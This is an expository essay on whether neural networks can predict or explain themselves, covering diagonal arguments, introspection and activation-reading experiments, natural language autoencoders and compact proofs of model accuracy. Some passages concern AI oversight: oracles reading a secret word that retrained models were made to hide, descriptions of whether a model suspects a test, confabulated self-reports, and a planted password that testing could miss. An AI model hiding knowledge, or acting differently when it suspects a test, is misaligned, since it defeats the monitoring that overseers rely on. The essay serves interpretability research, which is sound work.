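Predicting a system's behaviour can be impossible even when there is enough space to store a full description of it. Suppose a network has one neuron, which multiplies its input by −1, adds 1 and applies ReLU. An input of 0 gives an output of 1, and an input of 1 gives an output of 0. If the input is someone's prediction that the output will be 0 or 1, the prediction is always wrong, however powerful the computer that made it.

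This network is still fully explained, because its output is always 1 minus the prediction it receives. An outsider can also predict it fully. Anyone who knows that a computer will give the network a prediction of 0 can correctly predict an output of 1, as long as the network doesn't receive that second prediction. But no prediction of 0 or 1 can remain true after the network receives it.

Computer scientists call this kind of reasoning a diagonal argument, and Kleene's recursion theorem extends it to all programs. Suppose that a program H always finishes and correctly predicts the output of any program on any input. Another program could then take any program's text and an input, use H to predict the output, and output something else. By the recursion theorem, some program e does this with its own text. H is therefore wrong about e, so no program can correctly predict all programs. The proof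 depends on e being able to use its own text, so the possibility of self-description makes universal prediction impossible.

To contradict H, however, e has to run H, so e takes at least as long as H. A network that performs a fixed number of steps per token cannot run a predictor that needs more steps than that. Such a predictor can run the network and report the result, as long as the network does not see the report first. The diagonal argument therefore does not rule out a slower program that completely predicts a language model. Whether a faster program could do so is a separate question.

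Philosophers drew larger conclusions from similar arguments. In 1950, Karl Popper argued that no physical system could fully predict itself and inferred that even classical physics was not deterministic. In the 1960s, Donald MacKay imagined an instrument that displayed every detail of a person's brain. An outside observer could use it to describe the brain's state completely, but the person could not accept that description as correct, because believing it would change the brain. MacKay called this logical indeterminism.

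Popper's inference does not follow, because the one-neuron network is completely deterministic and still defeats every prediction it reads. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, argues that the paradox has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable, and shows only that nobody can make a prediction while acting to prove it false. The one-neuron network supports this reading, but the paradox still matters to anyone who plans to give a network reports about itself. A correct report about its weights stays correct after the network reads it, as long as the weights do not change, but reading a forecast of its next answer may change that answer and make the forecast wrong.

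Some forecasts remain correct even after the system reads them. The one-neuron network, for example, outputs 0.5 when it receives a prediction of 0.5. Any system has at least one such prediction if its prediction and output both lie between 0 and 1 and small changes in the prediction cause only small changes in the output. This argument doesn't cover a language model that reads a forecast as a series of tokens, because replacing one token can change its answer abruptly.

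### What a system can learn by observing itself

In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) claim a much broader limit. They consider a finite system that exchanges information with a finite environment across a boundary. The system and the environment must be separable, which in quantum physics means they are not entangled and each has a definite state of its own. Most of the system must also play no direct part in the exchange.

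The system uses reference frames to interpret what reaches the boundary. A reference frame is a physical standard that gives a measurement its meaning, as a metre stick does for length. In this model, it is a mechanism inside the system that reads some of the bits at the boundary and responds to them. The theorem is that a system cannot use a reference frame to find out the frame's size or its full input-output relation. It also cannot use the frame to find out how any other frame, in the same system or another, responds to inputs. The proof is that any nontrivial frame takes more bits to build than it reads, so it cannot read enough bits to count its own parts.

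Adding a supervisor to the system does not help, because the supervisor also observes the other components only across a boundary. Fields and colleagues apply this argument to a neural network during training. Each activation is available only to the units that come after it, and each weight only to its own connection. No component has access to the architecture, the full set of weights or the function the network computes. Fields and colleagues expect networks to invent explanations of their own behaviour, as people often do. This prediction is relevant to the experiments with self-explaining language models.

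Fields and colleagues say that a system may still have a model of itself and use it to influence its own parts, but they rule out building or testing such a model from observations alone. For classical systems, they derive the same limit from a theorem by Edward Moore about black boxes, devices whose insides nobody can see. No finite series of tests on a black box's inputs and outputs can establish what it computes. For example, it might contain a counter that changes its behaviour after a thousand tests.

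A system that can read the file of its own weights has an advantage over one that sees only samples of its own behaviour, because the file contains the mechanism. A frame that reads only a few bits at a time can still work through a long file in pieces if the system can store the results.

Fields and colleagues answer this too, citing Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can work out what an arbitrary program computes, even from the program's full text. But the theorem concerns programs that may run forever. A network that accepts inputs of limited length and takes a fixed number of steps has only finitely many inputs, and each run ends. In principle, trying every input would answer any question about the network's outputs, so the obstacle is the amount of work required.

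Their limits apply equally to outside observers, so they give no reason to think that another system with the same information could explain a network better than the network could explain itself.

### How a small machine can run a larger one

An interpreter can be smaller than the network it runs. In 1936, Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can imitate any other computing machine. Its tape holds the other machine's rules, current state and data. The universal machine looks up the rule that applies, carries it out, updates the state and data, and repeats. Its own rules cover only this routine, so imitating a larger machine takes more tape and more time but no additional rules. One universal machine, U15,2, has 15 internal states and two symbols, and therefore at most 30 rules.

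A language model can serve as the interpreter. A model that reads only texts of limited length and always gives the same answer to the same text has a finite number of possible states, so it cannot carry out every computation by itself. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Flan-U-PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, to a memory it could read and write. With suitable prompts, the combination exactly simulated U15,2 without any change to the model's weights.

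One objection is that the program connecting the model to the memory did some of the computing. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) removes this program and uses the model's own output as the memory. The model simulates a system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols, in which each rule depends on two symbols of the text. The text can grow much longer than the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so something outside the weights still has to store the rest.

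A system can store a description without having all of it in view. A network might have a trillion 16-bit weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Each weight has 65,536 possible values, so a single token could represent one weight. A context window of a million tokens would then hold a million weights, or one millionth of the network. Zhang and colleagues cite this mismatch in size as one reason why a language model resembles von Neumann's machine without its blueprint. The comparison is only partly apt, because von Neumann's constructor read its blueprint from a tape piece by piece and never had to view it all at once.

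An ordinary program can run the network in the same way, with the weights on a disk. It computes one neuron at a time, reading the incoming weights in order and keeping only a running total until it can store the neuron's activation. If each layer has 16,384 activations of 2 bytes, two layers need about 66 kilobytes of working memory. A language model also uses intermediate results from earlier tokens, but these can stay on the disk too.

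Running the larger network this way is slow. A disk that delivers 5 gigabytes per second takes 400 seconds to supply all 2 terabytes. If the program has to read every weight for every token, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes more than four and a half days. A language model that did the arithmetic by writing it out would be far slower. At ten tokens per multiplication and 100 tokens per second, it would take about 3,200 years to work out a single token of the larger network's answer. Both methods would give the exact result if they made no mistakes, but only the program that reads from the disk is remotely usable.

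Running a network in pieces is also easier than explaining it in pieces. To run it, a program needs to carry forward only the activations, and their number is fixed in advance. An interpreter looking for circuits has to remember what it found in earlier pieces, because a circuit may connect weights that are far apart in the file. To see every pair of pieces side by side in the million-token window, it would have to split the file into 2 million pieces of half a million weights each, which would form 2 trillion pairs. How much of this work it could avoid depends on the structure of the network, and can't be inferred from the existence of universal machines.

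### What physics allows

The storage needed for a large network's weights is far below the limits set by physics. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A trillion 16-bit weights take up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so erasing them all would require at least 5 × 10^−8 joules, roughly the energy needed to lift a one-milligram grain of sand by 5 millimetres. Real storage devices use far more energy than this, but a 2-terabyte disk, which could hold all these weights, is an ordinary product.

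There is also a limit on how much information can fit into a given space. *The limits of information* (Freiberger, 2014) explains how the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived it by imagining someone lowering a small package into a black hole. The package's entropy, which measures the information needed to specify its exact physical state, disappears from the outside world along with it. Total entropy cannot fall, so the black hole's entropy must rise by at least as much. The smallest possible rise depends on the package's mass m and radius r, and the package's entropy cannot exceed it. In bits, this maximum is 2πcmr/(ħ ln 2), where c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant.

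For a device that weighs one kilogram and has a radius of 10 centimetres, the Bekenstein bound is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. That is more than 10^29 times the number of bits needed to store the trillion weights. Freiberger notes that no existing storage device comes close to the bound.

A table of the network's output for every possible prompt would be too large to store. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5000, different prompts of 1,000 tokens. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that all the matter and energy in the universe could hold about 10^90 bits, based on the number of physical states available to them. Including gravity raises the estimate to about 10^120 bits, though Lloyd treats this figure as provisional because physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity.

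At one bit per row, a table for prompts of 18 tokens would use up the 10^90 bits, and one for prompts of 24 tokens would use up the 10^120. No one could have filled in the table for 1,000-token prompts either, since Lloyd calculates that the universe can have performed no more than about 10^120 elementary operations in its history. The network's behaviour on all these prompts can therefore be stored only as a procedure that produces each answer on request, not as a list. The weights are one such procedure, and they take up 1.6 × 10^13 bits.

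## Can a language model explain itself better than another model can?

One possible shortcut to explaining a language model is to ask it how it works. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried this with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. They gave it multiple-choice questions with an added hint, such as "The answer is B", and asked how its answer would change without the hint. Its prediction was fully correct in 8.9% of cases. After training on examples, a copy of Qwen3-8B predicted these changes correctly in 83.4% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B, a different model with the same training, did so in only 58.1%.

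Belinda Li calls this approach *introspective interpretability* in an essay of that name. Developers train a model to describe its own behaviour and internal workings accurately, instead of training a separate model to describe them. Researchers disagree about whether the copy's higher score shows that the model has special knowledge of itself.

### How researchers score an explanation

These experiments grew out of automated neuron explanation. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short descriptions of what activates individual neurons in GPT-2. To test a description, researchers give it to another language model, the simulator, which uses it to predict how strongly the neuron will activate on each token of a text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

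A good score shows that a description predicts when a neuron is active, but it doesn't show what the neuron does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the test cannot distinguish the neuron's role from something that merely occurs alongside it. If a test set contains French recipes but no other recipes or French text, the descriptions "recipes" and "French" will score equally well.

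Interventions give a stricter test, because the researchers change something and check whether the explainer predicted the result. Li and colleagues trained explainers to answer three kinds of question:

- What inputs activate a given feature? The reference answers were descriptions of features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into features.
- How does the output change if someone replaces an activation with one from a different text?
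- How does the output change if someone removes part of the input?

For the first two kinds, the explainer receives the feature or activation itself. A language model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers, and the researchers replace one of these lists with the activation. The subject network itself stays fixed, so "self-explanation" here means explanation by a retrained copy of it.

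### A copy, a relative and a stranger

In the feature-description task, the explainers described features of Llama-3.1-8B. A language model judged how closely each description matched the reference, and its scores are reported here on a scale from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues also tested the explainers on whole activations, which combine many features and were not in the explainers' training data.

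| Explainer | Match with reference descriptions | Correlation on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the subject) | 76.2 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B (close relative) | 77.0 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, conversion without pre-training | 63.9 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained conversion | 74.1 | 0.34 |
| Look-up of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 0.39 |
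| Llama-3.1-8B without explanation training (best of five attempts) | 40.1 | 0.43 |

The copy did much better than Qwen3-8B, especially on whole activations. It also learned faster. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on four measures, compared with 24% to 66% for Qwen3-8B.

But Llama-3-8B, a separate model with the same architecture and similar training, explained the subject as well as the copy did. Its activations have a 97% similarity to the subject's, compared with 21% for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.1% for Qwen3-8B. In general, the more similar an explainer's activations were to the subject's, the better it explained them. When the subject was Gemma-2-9B, the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions scored 57.1 against the reference descriptions, higher than the copy's 43.5.

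### Does the advantage come from self-knowledge?

A model's advantage in explaining itself is usually called privileged access. Li's essay defines it as explaining itself more accurately than another model could with equal training, equal computation and the same access to the first model's inputs and outputs. These conditions matter because a model could answer the hint question by redoing the multiple-choice question without the hint, and another model could learn just as much by running the same experiment on the first.

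The activation-replacement test shows how hard it is to tell what an explainer relies on. The copy of Qwen3-8B predicted the exact outcome in 64.0% of cases. A version that Li and colleagues trained without the activation still reached 59.9%, more than the 54.1% that Llama-3.1-8B reached with it. Most of the copy's success therefore did not depend on reading the activation, and may have come from its tendency to answer the underlying questions as the subject does.

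*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that such results follow from the architecture. A copy already uses the subject's internal format, while any other explainer has to learn to convert it, so the copy's advantage is not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. The results for Llama-3-8B support this reading. A shared format is still a practical benefit for someone who only wants good explanations, and Li counts it as a benefit in the essay.

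In some tests, models show no advantage in explaining themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how a model's behaviour would change in altered situations. Each model learned about itself and, in a separate run, about the other. The model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the model trained on its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that models also estimated their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are, no better than that of other models. An advantage on activations therefore does not imply an advantage on questions about behaviour.

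### Does a larger explainer do better?

In this experiment, having the same activation format as the subject network mattered more than size. Llama-3.1-70B has almost nine times as many weights as the subject network but explained it less well than the copy did. Its activations are lists of 8,192 numbers instead of 4,096, so it needs a conversion between the two formats. When Li and colleagues trained this conversion beforehand, the larger model did nearly as well as the copy on feature descriptions but still much worse on whole activations.

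Li and colleagues did not test a much smaller explainer, so it is still unknown whether one would be good enough. The look-up method in the table only finds the most similar feature in the training set and repeats its description. Even so, it beat Llama-3.1-70B on whole activations, which suggests that a simple program can provide rough descriptions given enough labelled examples.

A self-explainer also needs little extra storage. Li and colleagues trained one copy by freezing its original weights and adding a small set of new ones, and it scored 76.0, almost the same as the fully retrained copy. A network plus a small addition can therefore describe many of its own features. This doesn't reduce the computation needed to produce the descriptions, since the explainer still uses all 8 billion original weights for every token it writes.

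### Asking a model about a planted concept

A copy retrained to explain a network differs slightly from that network. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) instead asked unmodified Claude models about their own activations during the same run. He first recorded a model's activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words to get a vector representing the concept. He then added the vector to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

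An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept correctly. The order matters because a model could otherwise write "dust" because of the vector and then infer the injection from its own text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. Across 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one.

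To check whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey asked unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. The injections did not produce more yes answers. Random vectors worked less well even when they were stronger, with the model reporting an injection in 9 of 100 trials. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best, but performance among the others did not closely follow capability. Models trained only to predict text did no better than chance.

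Models can report an injection more easily than they can identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on large open models and found that the models could often tell that something was unusual without being able to say what. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes separate grading questions for whether the model claims to notice an injection and whether it names the right concept. If a model passes only the first, its report gives little information about the computation that triggered it.

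### Models that put activations into words

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models specifically to read activations and answer any question about them. Each oracle started as a copy of the model whose activations it read, which was either Claude Haiku 3.5 or one of three open models with 8 to 70 billion weights. One test used copies of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had retrained to give clues to a secret word without stating it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from these copies, but it named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

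An oracle might reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer as any reader of that text could. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 fictional people and then gave them only a person's name, so the facts were in the weights but not in the text. The oracles for the open models answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, against about 5% for models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly, but its training differed in several ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text reconstruction as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that standard tests of this kind can be passed without access to the subject model's internals.

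Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without reference answers. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short text. A second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training rewards both for making ĥ close to h. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

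FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so a method that always outputs the average scores 0 and a perfect method scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A perfect score is impossible for arbitrary activations because the text is too short. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each is 65,536 bits. A text of 500 tokens, the upper limit in these experiments, can carry at most about 8,300 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and readable English carries far less.

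The text can nevertheless describe something that affects the model's behaviour. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet about a carrot, the verbaliser's text mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in this text, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. When they added the difference to the model's activations, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, so the text captured at most part of the plan.

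### Fluent descriptions of things that are not there

The main failure of these methods is confabulation, a fluent and specific description of something that is not in the activations. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description wrongly listed the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals, as named in the passage. Activation oracles have a similar problem. Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracles often guess, because the oracles are not trained to express uncertainty.

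Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that separate true claims from false ones:

- Claims about the general theme of a passage were more often true than claims about names or quotations.
- True claims were more likely to appear again in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.
- Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the effect was too noisy to settle individual cases.

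They also checked whether the two models were using a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The first three signs come only from claims about the input text, which anyone can check, but nobody can look up whether a model "suspects a test". To evaluate such claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect the model's suspicion, for example by making test prompts more realistic, and found that the descriptions changed in the expected direction. This supports the general trend but not any single description. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post that criticises the method, quotes the researchers' warning that the verbaliser could infer things that the activation does not encode.

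A later experiment shows why good reconstruction is weak evidence for individual claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether true descriptions of activations score higher on reconstruction than false ones. The true description scored higher in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations, but in only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent copies of itself in which one, two or four claims had been made false. Chance would be 50%. Training rewards whatever distinguishes one activation from another, and a description can do that while getting details wrong. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), users of these autoencoders nonetheless rely mainly on the reconstruction score.

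More training does not reliably reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by extending the method. The extended method can also draw on activations from several layers and positions. They also found that long training can lower performance on some of the auditing tasks people want these tools for.

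### How much of the network the answers cover

Even an accurate description of an activation leaves out how the network produced it. Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a variant that would describe what happens between an earlier layer and a later one, but the work is still at an early stage.

The descriptions of single features are also imprecise. For features that the copy of Llama-3.1-8B had not seen in training, predictions based on its descriptions had an average correlation of 0.45 with the real activations, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The reference descriptions did no better, at 0.43, so the problem comes partly from the labels used to train the explainers.

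Describing every activation would also take an enormous amount of text. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a 1,000-token prompt produces 32,000 activations at the layer outputs alone. At 500 tokens per description, that comes to 16 million tokens, and the next prompt would need a new set of descriptions.

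## What has to be short: the description of the network or the argument about it?

Some researchers doubt that anyone needs an inventory of every activation in a language model. Bushnaq does not understand how GPT-4 can talk, and he compares himself to a 17th-century scholar looking at a Toyota Corolla. The scholar needs to learn how a combustion engine works. He does not need a description of every plate and cable, and he is not worried about how long the car's blueprint should be. For now, Bushnaq wants interpretability to give him a sketch of a program that he could write by hand and that could talk.

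Jason Gross, a researcher in interpretability and software verification, replied that Bushnaq had the wrong length in mind. Gross argued that the thing to shorten is the trace, the full record of every arithmetic step when the network runs on every text in its training data, rather than the list of weights. A scholar who knew that sparks ignite petrol could follow a frame-by-frame account of the Corolla's moving parts and eventually accept that such a car can move. He would lack only a version short enough to hold in his head. Similarly, anyone can follow the individual additions and multiplications in a neural network, so on this view understanding the network means finding a shorter argument to replace the trace.

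The list of weights can be far shorter than the trace. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network with 8,320 weights and estimated that running it on every possible input takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A short description also doesn't guarantee a short argument. AlphaZero's training recipe is a short description of its network, but it doesn't help prove anything about the network's moves.

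### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

Gross and colleagues measure an explanation by the proofs it makes possible. Each proof combines a program with a theorem. The program reads a network's weights and returns a number, such as 95%. The theorem, which the researchers prove by hand, states that for any weights this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves a lower bound on its accuracy. The theorem is short, so the proof's length is roughly the number of steps the program takes. A proof is compact if checking it takes less computation than running the network on every input.

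Some proofs about a network's accuracy require no understanding of how it works. Anyone can prove that the accuracy is at least 0%, and anyone with enough computing power can run the network on every input and count the correct answers. In the podcast episode *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross describes a range of proofs between these two. If a network is always right, running it on half the inputs and counting the rest as failures proves an accuracy of 50% with half the work. An explanation is useful if it leads to a better bound than this for the same work.

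The length includes only the work of checking the proof, not the time people spend studying the network or the computing power they use to find the proof.

Dividing the work into theorem and program also brings the positions of Gross and Bushnaq closer together. The theorem holds for any weights, so it is more like the principle of the combustion engine than the blueprint of one car. The program measures how closely a particular network follows that principle. But nobody knows whether language models have such a principle. Another participant in the discussion with Bushnaq suspected that they might not have "key internal gears", and that any short sketch would be disappointing.

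### A network that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues tested the method on a task called Max-of-K, in which a network reads K whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. In the main experiment K is 4, the longest sequence for which they could feasibly check every input. The network is a transformer with a single layer, and it works in four steps:

1. It converts each number in the sequence into a list of 32 values.
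2. An attention head, a component that combines information from different positions, gives each position a score. The score depends on the number there and on the last number in the sequence.
3. The head converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and adds up what the positions contribute in proportion to their shares.
4. The network adds a direct contribution from the last number and produces a score for each of the 64 possible answers. The highest score wins.

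The trained networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. On average, a number gets 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. In a sequence of 41, 40 and two much smaller numbers, 41 gets more than three quarters of the attention. In the sequence 12, 41, 30, 7, 41 gets roughly 800,000 times as much attention as 30. The copying fails for the smallest numbers, up to about 6, but only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of these. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all sequences, after training on fewer than 2.5% of them.

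There are 64⁴, or 16.8 million, possible sequences of four numbers. The brute-force proof runs the network on all of them, and each additional number in the sequence multiplies the work by at least 64.

A much shorter proof relies on only one fact about the mechanism, that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number. The head takes a weighted average, so a mixture of different smaller numbers can do no more harm than the worst of them alone. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the sequence (12, 41, 30, 7), these include (12, 41, 12, 7) and (30, 41, 30, 7). If the network is right on all the simplified sequences with the same largest and last numbers, it must also be right on the original. The proof assumes the worst possible order of the numbers.

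There are only 87,360 possible combinations of a largest number, a last number and a different smaller number. This "cubic" proof takes about 34 million operations, some 4 million times fewer than brute force. It proves an average accuracy of 95.3%.

The amount of computation saved grows quickly with the length of the sequence. For sequences of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and proved an average accuracy of 88.4%.

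### Proofs that look at two numbers at a time

To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues had to consider only two numbers at a time and assume the worst about the third, instead of checking all combinations of three. This can make a bound needlessly low. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 points to the right answer's lead when the last number is even and nothing when it is odd, while another part does the opposite. The lead is always 10 points, but taking the worst case of each part separately gives a lead of 0, because it assumes the last number is odd for the first part and even for the second.

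If the effect of one part depends mostly on the last number, researchers can avoid this by including that part's average effect when they calculate the worst case of the other part. In the example, this restores the lead of 10. The technique raised the average accuracy established by the proofs that use pairs of numbers from 34.9% to 70.2%. It only helps researchers who know which parts of the network depend on which numbers.

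The attention scores can also be simplified. They form a table with 64 rows, one for each possible last number, and 64 columns, one for each number that might receive attention. The rows are almost identical, so a list of 64 values nearly describes the whole table. The main pattern in the table is about 620 times as strong as the next.

The table below compares five of the proofs for sequences of four numbers. The number of possible values is v (64), the length of the sequence is k (4), and the length of the network's internal lists is d (32). The amounts of computation leave out constant factors.

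| Proof | Growth of the cost | Estimated operations | Average accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(k+1)·k·d | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.07 billion |
| Three numbers at a time | v³·k² | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,384 |
| Two numbers at a time | v²·k² + v²·d | 2.1 million | 70.2% | 8,192 |
| Two, with simplified attention scores | v²·k² + v·d² + v²·d | 4.2 million | 67.5% | 4,096 |
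| Two, without multiplying out the attention matrices | v²·k² + v·d + v²·d | 2.1 million | 31.6% | 4,096 |

The last column measures how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the values that someone would still have to observe if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure were correct. For brute force, these are the 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million sequences.

The term v²·d remains in all three of the shortest proofs because Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part about copying. They did not understand how the network copies 64 different numbers using lists of only 32 values, so they had to work through the whole table of results in their proofs.

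### Does more understanding give a better proof?

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 networks trained from different random starting points. The strategies were brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants that consider two numbers at a time. They also tested the approach on another 604 networks with longer sequences or more possible values.

Shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained, which fits the idea that short proofs require understanding. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive. It partly results from how they define the measures, since both the number of unexplained dimensions and the running time grow with the number of cases a program has to go through one by one.

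Comparing proofs of the same length gives better evidence. Across the 151 networks, the bounds were tighter when the simplified attention scores described the network more accurately. For the strategy with the clearest trend, differences in this accuracy accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds. An explanation that matches a network more closely therefore supports a stronger conclusion, even without a longer proof.

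Across all the strategies together, however, the proofs that used more understanding had worse bounds. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. People use more understanding to write shorter proofs, but shortening a proof usually loses some detail, and the extra understanding recovers only part of the loss.

The cubic proof's bound of 95.3% leaves about 787,000 sequences unconfirmed, although the average network fails on only about 13,000. Testing a random sample would give a much more accurate estimate of the failure rate, but it could miss a planted password. The proof takes every input into account, so it limits how many rare failures there can be. To rule them out, it would have to confirm every sequence.

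The theorem also doesn't quite cover the actual networks, because it is about exact real numbers, while computers round the result of each operation. Gross and colleagues left the effect of rounding to later work.

### Why small errors make proofs long or loose

The last two rows of the table show the main obstacle to scaling up these proofs. The network calculates its attention scores by multiplying four matrices (tables of weights). Each matrix contains a main pattern and a small remainder that looks like noise. In the real network, the remainders have little effect on the scores because their positive and negative parts mostly cancel. A proof has to establish this, and the simplest way is to multiply the matrices and look at the result. Anyone who skips the multiplication has to assume that the remainders combine in the worst possible way.

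The worst case can be far from the real one even in a simple example. Suppose that every entry in the four remainders is either +e or −e at random, for some small number e. Each multiplication then adds up 32 products with random signs, so the sum is typically √32, or about 5.7, times the size of one product. But if nobody knows the signs, a proof has to allow for a sum 32 times the size of one product. After three multiplications, the worst case is about 180 times the typical size. For a network with lists of 4,096 values instead of 32, it would be about 260,000 times.

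Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors". When they simplified each attention matrix separately and assumed the worst case for the remainders, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became trivial. A more careful method raised the bound to 31.6%, less than half of the 67.5% they could prove by working with the product of the matrices.

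Multiplying four matrices takes little compute in a network this small, and Gross told Filan that it would not take too much in large networks either. The difficulty comes from steps such as ReLU between the multiplications, because the matrices on either side can't be combined into one. A proof then has to cover all the ways neurons might switch on and off, which can take as much work as running the network on every input.

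Some noise comes from parts of the network that do useful work elsewhere. If a network stores many features as nearly perpendicular directions, each interferes slightly with the others. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, but confirming this for a million particular directions means checking about 500 billion pairs. Gross said confirming it much faster would require either solving open problems in computer science or choosing the directions systematically instead of at random.

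Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why noise does not build up from layer to layer. If so, even someone who understood every meaningful part of a network could not write a proof that was both short and tight. In 2025, Gross was advising projects that retrain networks to suppress the noise, which would make proofs easier but would change the network under study. Another option is to give up proof and estimate the noise's effect by assuming that it behaves randomly. Gross nevertheless said that he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to scaling up the proofs.

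### Using proofs to compare explanations

Compact proofs can also show which of two competing explanations is more complete. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine permutations. A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them, and there are 120. The network receives two permutations and must output the permutation that has the same effect as applying both.

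Two earlier teams had reverse-engineered such networks and described different algorithms. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks represent permutations as matrices and multiply them. Dashiell Stander and colleagues proposed that each neuron sorts the permutations into sets called cosets and treats all members of a coset alike. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. In a typical case, the network's weights encode five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and each permutation shuffles these points. There is at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points.

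To test an explanation, Wu and colleagues use it to build an idealised network and calculate how far that network's right answer leads every wrong one. They then calculate the largest possible difference between the outputs of the idealised and real networks. Whenever the lead is larger than the difference, the real network must also be right. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because it makes the difference large and the guaranteed accuracy low.

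The explanation shortens the proof because the idealised network is highly symmetric. The score of a candidate answer z for the permutations x and y depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes x. The correct answer's lead over the runner-up is therefore the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so one run of the idealised network finds it. The full proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

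The proof established an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks Wu and colleagues trained, and established nothing for roughly half. When they examined the failures, they found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. Some, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. The researchers learned from the failed proofs that they did not yet understand all of their networks. Among the 55 networks without these visible departures from the explanation, the average lower bound on accuracy was 91.7%.

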